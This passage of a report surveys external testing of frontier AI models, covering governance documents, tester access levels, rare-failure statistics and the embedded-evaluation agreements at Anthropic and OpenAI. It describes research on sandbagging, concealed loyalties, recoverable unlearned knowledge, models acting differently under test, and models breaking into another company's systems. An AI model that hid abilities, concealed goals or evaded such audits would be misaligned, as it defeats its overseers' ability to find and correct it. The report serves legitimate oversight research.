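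The developers' own position is less strict than the EU's Code. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a process in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then assess its safeguards. Outsiders can check or add to either stage "where appropriate", which leaves open whether they test the model at all. The Forum accepts that outsiders can bring independence and missing expertise, and that they may build confidence in a developer's claims. The Code also uses the word "appropriate", but about how much access outside evaluators get, and its signatories must usually have an outside evaluation.

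In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a much stricter arrangement, in which independent auditors examine whole companies, including their security and their use of unreleased models. Each audit would state one of four levels of assurance. They consider the lowest level equal to the best current practice and say the top two are not yet feasible. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. The last category would include harm to people whom lists of attackers and catastrophes tend to miss.

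Their proposal also covers models that change after testing. Auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse automatically once those conditions changed. The email firm's supplier could then not keep advertising a test of the old model. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they would gain business if the idea spread. That is a reason to examine the costs carefully, but it does not make their account of the present gap less accurate.

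### The United States and the Paris Call

The US government has chosen voluntary testing with a narrow scope. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which officials could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed the framework by its deadline in early August. The tests are meant to show how well a model can carry out cyber attacks. The 30-day maximum is about 21 working days, which is close to the minimum that the EU's Code expects for most evaluations.

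"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on developers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the result was a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Developers that saw this happen might well be reluctant to decline an invitation to be tested.

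The public knows little about how the tests work. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Keeping the attacks secret is easy to defend, since a published list could help criminals. Publishing how much access testers get, or how officials decide that a result is serious, seems less dangerous. Outside testers need those details to copy the government's method or judge whether it is any good.

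Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compared three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, giving the government legal power to do embedded testing that now requires the developer's permission. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

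State laws mainly require developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The requirement may still have some effect, because customers and journalists can compare developers' answers. But a developer can disclose that outsiders took part without giving them enough access to find much.

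Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the latest international document, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", a formula developers already used, and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that month that the Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Since nobody has defined when testing is appropriate, it would be hard to show that a signatory had broken the testing promise.

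### What the documents leave to negotiation

The table compares five of these documents on the questions of access, coverage and disclosure.

| Document | Force | Access for testers | Flaws to look for | Who learns of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Voluntary; still a draft | Not in the published scope | Risks to any type of AI system | Report required; readers not named in the scope |
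| OWASP guide and manual | Voluntary | Agreed for each exercise | Security, safety and robustness | Whoever receives the team's report |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it | Independent testers encouraged; no set level | Security weaknesses | Operators, through a public process for reporting weaknesses |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law | "Appropriate"; 20 business days or more for most evaluations | Four named risks, plus others on a similar scale | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
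| US testing framework | Voluntary | Up to 30 days before release | Hacking ability | The government |

The guides and draft standards agree on most of the process. A team should decide what it is worried about, plan its attacks, carry them out, write up the results and pass them to somebody who can fix the problems. Several also expect the organisation to test again after a fix or a major update. Agreement came easily, perhaps because a developer can follow all of these steps and still choose what outsiders see and what the public reads.

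Contracts settle much of what the standards, guides and laws leave open. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who share non-public information with outside assessors usually do so on individually negotiated terms, which the public rarely sees. The developer can strongly influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what anybody publishes. An evaluator that depends on future invitations has little leverage to object. Secrecy reduces that leverage further, because a small testing group cannot cite better terms that a rival developer gave someone else.

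The email firm could take its plan from the Japanese guide and its phases from OWASP, and write ETSI's rules on retesting into the contract. If the AI developer also followed ETSI, the firm could report its finding through a public channel, and the developer would have to tell its other business customers about any fix. That is more help than the firm would have had in 2024. But the testers and the manager would still have to decide whether an unsent draft counts as a failure, and the firm could not make its supplier reveal how the model works. None of the five documents in the table sets a deadline for telling the firm's own customers that their names could have leaked.

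## How much access do testers need?

How much access testers need depends on what they want to show. Ordinary use of a chatbot is enough to show that it can give dangerous advice, because one dangerous answer proves it. Showing that it does so less than once in 10,000 conversations requires either a huge number of conversations or access to the model's internal probabilities. No kind of access is yet enough to show that a model has no hidden loyalties.

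The argument for deeper access dates back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). At the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mainly black-box access. Casper and colleagues pointed out that such testing cannot rule out failures, because there are too many possible inputs to search. They wanted auditors to disclose their access, and developers to grant more access for audits meant to be more rigorous.

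Researchers use the labels black-box, grey-box and white-box differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count most fine-tuning as grey-box, and reserve white-box for testers who can also rewrite the training objective. Reports would be clearer if they listed what the testers could see and change.

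### Black-box access can mean more than a chat window

When a model refuses a request, ordinary black-box testers cannot easily tell why. The model may lack the ability, its training may have taught it to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the request. A developer can make the reason clear while still showing the testers only text.

Switching the filters off shows how much they contribute. Suppose a type of attack succeeds twice in 1,000 attempts with the filters on and 200 times with them off. The filters are then blocking nearly all the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and one hole in them would undo most of the protection. Testers with access only to the public product would have seen just the two successes and might have credited the model's training.

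A helpful-only model has no refusal training, which is the other obstacle. If the model still fails a hacking task with good tools and a large budget, the most likely explanation is that it lacks the ability. Testers can also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, to see when a behaviour first appeared.

Some developers show testers a model's raw reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. Charnock and colleagues say this can help testers distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on the model's abilities. The reasoning is useful evidence, but Casper and colleagues warned that the reasons models give for their answers tend not to match how the models reached those answers.

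### What a thousand clean answers prove

Suppose the email assistant's leak rate *p* were one in 10,000 instead of one in a hundred. A team making *n* = 1,000 independent attempts would then miss the flaw about nine times out of ten, because the chance of seeing no leak is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or 0.905.

The same formula gives the highest failure rate still plausible after a clean test. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 attempts without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an assistant that handled a million such messages a day would produce 3,000 leaks. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 clean attempts.

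The bound applies only to the kind of input the team sampled. A team that sends one message thirty thousand times learns little about how the model would answer a differently worded one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An average over typical messages may therefore greatly understate the risk from an attacker, who can choose the wording.

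Angell and colleagues also measured how much testers can miss when they sample only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when asked once, each giving a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

Some of that increase could come from mistakes by the AI scorer, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. If a scorer wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, and its errors were independent, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm over 10,000 samples.

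### Reading probabilities instead of counting failures

Access to token probabilities, a form of grey-box access, can greatly reduce the number of samples testers need. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a probability for every possible next one. Suppose the assistant would leak the list by writing a command three tokens long, and the probabilities of those tokens, each given the ones before it, are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole command, 0.0001. The tester can measure this failure with one run of the model, while 1,000 ordinary samples would probably miss it.

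But the product covers only that exact command. The assistant might leak the list in many other ways, so the figure is a lower bound on the leak rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about harmful instructions, where the probability of one specific text may not reflect the chance of getting useful help.

Angell and colleagues deal with this by sampling from a modified copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the change. The method is called importance sampling. For *k* sampled answers, the estimated failure rate is

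(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*),

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, *P* is the answer's probability under the original model, and *Q* is its probability under the copy.

In a simplified case, the copy gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and the original 0.01% of the time. Each harmful answer from the copy counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a failure. In 500 samples, the copy gives about 100 harmful answers, which add up to 0.05 of a failure. Dividing that by 500 gives the original's rate of 0.01%. Five hundred samples from the original would most likely have contained no failures.

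Real answers differ in how much they count toward the estimate, which makes it noisier. Angell and colleagues still matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they needed the model's weights, the numbers set by training, to build the copy. They hope later versions will need only token probabilities and the ability to start the model's answer for it. They also tested only single requests to models without a reasoning stage, so the savings may differ for an agent that works for hours.

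In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of the modified copy, and regularly shift effort to the partial answers that seem most likely to end in failure. This method also beats ordinary sampling, and could suit developers that will let testers resume a partial answer but will not share weights.

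Jones and colleagues try to predict the worst request among many that nobody has tried. They estimate the probability *p* of a harmful answer for each test request and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The method assumes that future users will send the same kinds of request as the testers, which an attacker with a new idea would not do.

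### What the deeper levels add

Grey-box testers may also see how each filter responds to a message, so when an attack fails, they know which layer stopped it. Testers with white-box access can test each filter separately from the model.

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that earlier training suppressed but did not remove. It matters most for models that users can also fine-tune, but it can also show whether a closed model scored poorly because it lacks the ability being tested.

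Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. Testers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to find patterns in them. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might change its answers to please conservative or liberal users. A black-box tester can only compare many answers. If testers with access to the activations could not train a probe to identify which kind of user was asking, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers in this way. It would not be conclusive, because a better probe might succeed.

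*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses activations, but to search for rare failures. This search is easier with activations than with text because activations can change by small amounts, while text changes in whole tokens.

Gradients show how a small change to an input or a weight would affect the output. Testers can use them to move step by step towards a failure instead of guessing. Full white-box access also lets testers change activations while the model runs and fine-tune it towards any objective.

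### What happened when testers tampered with models

The best evidence that such access changes results comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight "unlearning" methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which gave them 65 versions to test. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the input and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights.

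The original model got 70% on a multiple-choice test of the hazardous knowledge. The most successful unlearning method cut that to 26%, about the score expected from guessing. The best input attack raised the score to only 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A black-box team would have concluded that the knowledge was gone when nearly all of it was still recoverable.

Recovery also took little training, since the fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps. Only one unlearning method mostly resisted these attacks, and it produced models that struggled with ordinary conversation.

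Che and colleagues also examined whether tampering could help testers assess closed models, which most attackers can reach only through inputs. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best input attack. On 60 versions, fine-tuning also matched or beat a private UK AISI input attack that most of the team could not see. Tampering results may therefore give a cautious estimate of what future input attacks could achieve, though the five exceptions show that this is not guaranteed.

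Adding tampering results also improved predictions of the worst input attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors, a useful but modest gain. All the models came from one small base model, and a parallel experiment on refusals, with nine models, found no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks.

A cautious estimate can also mislead. If this were a closed model, a tester who reported 66% would greatly exaggerate what users could get from it today, since the best input attack reached only 28%. The higher figure becomes the relevant one if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

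### Looking for hidden behaviour

Deeper access has a more mixed record when testers look for something a model conceals. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to detect sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability in a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five harmless odd habits as a distraction. The other team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompts and probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

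Fine-tuning was more useful than that score suggests. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a tester who only wants to know what a model can do may not care why the first score was low. The researchers had trained the sandbagging models to underperform unless a password appeared, and sandbagging that arose another way could be harder to undo.

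Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, provide the strongest evidence against the case for white-box access. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it, and asked an AI investigator to identify the behaviour using different tools. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool, a black-box one in which a second model wrote a varied set of prompts.

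White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but gave little or no benefit on harder ones. One tool cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, often underused its tools, mistook noise for evidence or failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a stronger investigator might get more out of the same access. Still, a developer that gives activations to a team with no experience of reading them may gain little.

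Sometimes testers need information about the model more than access to it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme actions that favoured one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. Five standard black-box techniques never detected the loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it favoured. Even then, no technique detected it more than 17% of the time.

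An AI monitor that read random samples of the training data picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it became less precise as their share fell. This would help against an outsider who had tampered with a developer's data, but much less against a dishonest developer, which could hand over a clean copy.

### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate dimensions. They combine these into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

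| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, raw reasoning and filters that testers can switch off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards, statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: token probabilities, fine-tuning, filter responses | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings for tools and sampling | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
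| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to filters | Full internal reports and transcripts, breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or when the release decision depends on the results |

AL1, the lowest level, includes more than a customer gets, so a developer that offers only its public product does not meet it. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. AL3 is more experimental. They wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, so most of the evidence for it comes from open models.

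The levels are not entirely consistent about time. Charnock and colleagues say AL1 testers have too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, but the minimum at AL1 is 20 business days, the same as at AL2.

More of one dimension can sometimes make up for less of another. Token probabilities reduce the number of samples a team needs, which helps when time is short. But Charnock and colleagues argue that the dimensions are not real substitutes for one another. Even with the full training data, a team would find some hidden triggers very hard to uncover through queries. A team with one week could make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports. Lamerton and Roger's experiment supports the general point, since asking the model more questions did not replace reading its training data.

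### The case against deep access

Developers have good reasons to be careful. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or account monitoring, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Giving testers less than the full weights also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that testers could use token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and might be able to use activations and gradients to reconstruct some of its parameters.

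Successful tests also produce a record of attacks that beat the developer's filters. That record would be useful to criminals, and each additional tester could leak it. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model for a real cyber attack. Even honest testers who work for several developers may unintentionally carry design secrets from one to another.

Secure access also takes staff time to provide. Somebody has to set it up, supervise it and answer the testers' questions, and the few employees who know how may already be busy preparing the release.

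The hardest objection to white-box access is that ordinary attackers cannot read a closed model's gradients or retrain it however they like, so a test that requires these things may reveal little about the danger those attackers pose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages. The results faithfully show how the system would behave in practice, the method works whatever is inside the system, and the developer takes fewer risks. In AuditBench, black-box tools did best even when white-box tools were available, which strengthens this case. A team with three weeks might well find more exploitable holes by attacking the product than by studying activations.

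This objection holds for claims about what outsiders can do to a closed product today, but it is weaker for other claims. Some developers let customers fine-tune their closed models, and thieves could steal the weights. Attackers can also study open models and try what they learn on closed ones. Casper and colleagues noted that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 had started this way. A hidden loyalty can also do harm without an outside attacker.

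Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of more access might outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. This reason is weak because a company may willingly offer a chat interface and still be right to refuse access to its weights. A better argument is that developers can often give testers deeper access without handing over the model itself.

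### Interfaces, secure rooms and enclaves

One way is to use a structured interface, which runs the testers' analyses on the developer's servers and returns the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access when testers can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights. In one version, testers write their code using a mock model, and the developer then runs that code on the real one.

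An interface that gives testers a model's internal values still has to restrict what it returns, because some combinations of those values would let testers reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore propose that a developer be able to object to a particular request and have someone rule on the objection. Unless that person is independent, a developer could refuse the most revealing tests and cite security as the reason.

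Testers can also work on site, in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and activity logs reduce the risk further. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer's own employees, who are already trusted with these secrets, may be a greater risk than testers, because rivals regularly try to recruit them. On-site work is flexible but expensive, and it does not reduce the demand for supervisors.

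Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of an audit team, or having an AI model summarise it for the auditors. Auditors who saw only the summary would have to trust it, which is awkward if the developer's own model wrote it.

Secure enclaves can protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's test questions. An enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks this fingerprint against code it has approved before sending in its model or questions. The enclave then runs the test, releases the overall scores and shuts down.

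*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such test to combine a company's proprietary model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with another organisation's private questions. OpenMined, a non-profit, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the responses. The enclave added less than 5% to the computing cost. The test was an advance on the 2024 trial in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, which used an open-source model as a stand-in for Anthropic's own. NIST is working with OpenMined on similar methods that could inform voluntary standards.

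Enclaves still require trust. Trask and colleagues explain that the guarantees fail if the chipmaker and the cloud provider conspire, and nobody outside the chipmaker can inspect the lowest layers of the chip's software. In this pilot the enclave ran on Google's cloud, so the cloud provider and the model's owner belonged to the same company. The evaluators therefore depended heavily on the chipmaker's honesty.

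Larger models would need many connected machines. In the pilot, legal agreements and code reviews took more effort than the computing. The pilot ran a fixed list of questions and returned overall scores, which suits a benchmark, but red-teamers need to read individual answers. The evaluators also did not see the model's internals. An enclave could in principle run white-box tests, but both sides would first have to approve the code.

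### Matching the access to the claim

The email firm can manage with black-box access, because it wants to know what outsiders can make its assistant do. But if the assistant leaks the list once in a hundred tries, the testers need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a leak. If the firm worries about leaks as rare as one in 10,000, it should ask its supplier for token probabilities, since 30,000 tries would be hard to fit into two weeks.

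A developer that says its safeguards stop outside attackers should let testers attack the finished product, then repeat the attacks with the filters off. Testers would find weak points faster if they could see the filters' responses. Access to gradients might reveal more attacks, but a team could reasonably do without it.

To claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, testers need access to at least a helpful-only version. If the model might be sandbagging, or if the developer says it has removed the ability, testers should also be able to fine-tune the model. For models with public weights, fine-tuning should be compulsory, because anyone can download and fine-tune them. A team without this access should say only that it failed to draw the ability out.

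Testers looking for hidden loyalties or triggers have the strongest case for white-box access, and they also need the training data and enough time to study both the model and the data. Even with all of that, current methods miss too much for a clean result to rule out a hidden loyalty or trigger.

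## What access do developers give, and what has gone wrong?

Outside testers got deeper access to some leading AI companies in 2026 than in 2025, but each company still sets its own terms. Anthropic has given six METR employees access similar to what Anthropic's own staff have. OpenAI has signed narrower agreements with four organisations. By early December one of them, Apollo Research, was arguing publicly with OpenAI about how much Apollo's testers could see. Access also carries risks for people who never agreed to a test. In July 2026, tests at two outside organisations reached real computer systems.

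### Less than a week before release

AISI and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2025. The EU's Code of Practice expects at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators often had limited time, access and information.

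A week is long enough to run tests that a team has already built, but it leaves little time to follow up a strange result, improve the test harness or find out whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. METR needs at least one to two weeks to estimate a model's time horizon. A short test can still find serious flaws, but a clean result after five days mostly shows that the team's existing attacks did not work.

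Developers can give testers more time by sharing an unfinished version of a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI gave the testers of its o3 model both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. The testers included METR, Apollo Research, the US and UK government institutes, and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. But testers who start early spend most of their time on a version the public will never use, then have to check quickly whether their findings still hold for the released version.

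Early checkpoints are also useful for comparison. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page describes a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, which compared the model with its pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models. If a behaviour increases from one checkpoint to the next, the developer has a clue about which part of training caused it.

Testers had more freedom over methods than over time. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of hacking, deception, long autonomous tasks and the planning of laboratory work. The outside teams used their own methods, which avoids the problem of a developer designing the tests for its own model, but OpenAI still decided whom to invite and when they could start.

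By autumn 2026, Apollo Research considered testing the final checkpoint inadequate. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do harm inside the company developing it long before its release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

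Apollo had been preparing to become an embedded tester, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion. But its point about company procedures is hard to dispute, because a tester can't learn from a chat window, or even from a model's weights, whether anyone reads the alerts from a monitoring system.

### Documents and interviews

METR had already started examining companies as well as models. When it reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, METR received existing, unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. It tried to mark every conclusion that relied on this material, so that readers could see which ones they had to take on trust.

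METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a later, larger exercise in which each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also told METR how its staff used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR plans to repeat the exercise at intervals instead of tying it to product launches. This should reduce the pressure of a release date, and it also covers models that a company uses internally but may never sell.

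Testers who rely on documents and interviews can only ask for things they know exist. If a developer has investigated an alarming incident and filed the report under a project name outsiders wouldn't recognize, an honest employee might answer every question METR asks without mentioning the incident. A tester who works in the building for months is more likely to hear about it.

### METR at Anthropic

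Anthropic comes closest to treating testers as employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish, so standards differ even within one company.

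The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because examiners work for a government agency with legal powers and a bank cannot make them leave. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could complain publicly but would have no legal power to stay.

METR has published uncomfortable findings despite its close contact with developers. In November, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR reported on how the company was using AI to speed up the development of new models. According to NPR, the report worried people who fear that AI companies are close to having AI build more powerful AI without human help. Some of them called for new rules against it.

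### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, and OpenAI was under pressure after its models broke into another company's systems in July. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles give OpenAI time to fix problems before findings are published.

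The agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. The table shows what each was due to examine.

| Testers | Team and time | Subject | What they were due to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
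| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the quality of its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
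| Goodfire | A group of interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The models' internals |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can also reward cheating. OpenAI chose which reinforcement learning run METR would examine, and could have used that choice to steer METR towards something harmless. But it chose its largest run to date, the most important case, which makes the narrow scope easier to defend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities within that run.

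Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in the most detail. Transluce's staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and can run some of their own tests. They can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish each request, OpenAI's answer and the effect on Transluce's conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

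Publishing the requests is sensible because it lets outsiders notice if a developer refuses nine requests out of ten, or everything to do with one model. Outsiders usually cannot judge the refusal of a particular document, for which the developer may have a good reason. The prospect of publication may also make a developer more reluctant to refuse.

Six weeks is longer than the Code's 20 business days, though it includes the Christmas holidays. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details still to be agreed.

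### Is this what OpenAI promised?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's testers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list.

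OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the arrangement as "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use.

Both descriptions can be accurate. Seeing unreleased checkpoints and raw reasoning is deep access by the standards of 2025, but much less than an employee has. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view. He welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. He also points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

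The missing Slack access matters more for some questions than for others. METR can probably look for cheating in a training run without reading what engineers say to each other. But Apollo was asked to assess whether models had tried to undermine controls during internal use at OpenAI. An engineer who saw something odd might well have mentioned it to a colleague without filing a report. OpenAI could reasonably object that Slack also contains personal messages and unrelated trade secrets. Letting testers request searches on agreed topics would address much of that objection.

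Employees must also feel free to speak. OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers in autumn 2026, and they then wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them have made former colleagues afraid to work with outside organisations as they used to. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the July break-in. In *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026), Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

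These accounts come from people who lost their jobs, and according to the letter, other versions of events were circulating. For testers, the reasons for the dismissals matter less than what the remaining staff believe. If employees think that speaking frankly to an outsider could end their careers, adding names to the approved list will not help much.

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

The disagreement became public in early December, less than a month after the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also accused Apollo of trying to sway OpenAI's decision while the two sides were still talking, which he called disappointing.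 *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements.

Meinke was talking about the full scope and Chen about the initial access. OpenAI may have meant the limited access as a starting point, while Apollo understood it as the whole job. In the quoted reply, Chen did not say what Apollo would get later, or when. Those details would show whose description is more accurate.

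The November terms make Apollo's complaint easier to assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions:

- Does training give models a reason to undermine their developer's controls?
- Can tests provoke them into trying?
- Have they tried while OpenAI was using them internally?
- Would their reasoning give them away?

Access to one part of one model's training could help answer the question about training, but only for that model, and it could not show what models did when staff used them. If Meinke's description of the scope is correct, Apollo cannot do the job that OpenAI announced. Nightingale reached the same conclusion in a memo, calling the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

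OpenAI's announcement left room for this argument because it promised Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data for the first stage, without saying who would choose them or what counted as relevant. The plural "models" suggests more than one, but a company could defend almost any selection under this wording. The EU's Code, which promises "appropriate" access, has a similar weakness.

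EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said from the start that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead with OpenAI's agreement that it could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. That condition was probably wise, because a tester without this right might have had to choose between leaving quietly and putting its name to an assessment it did not believe in.

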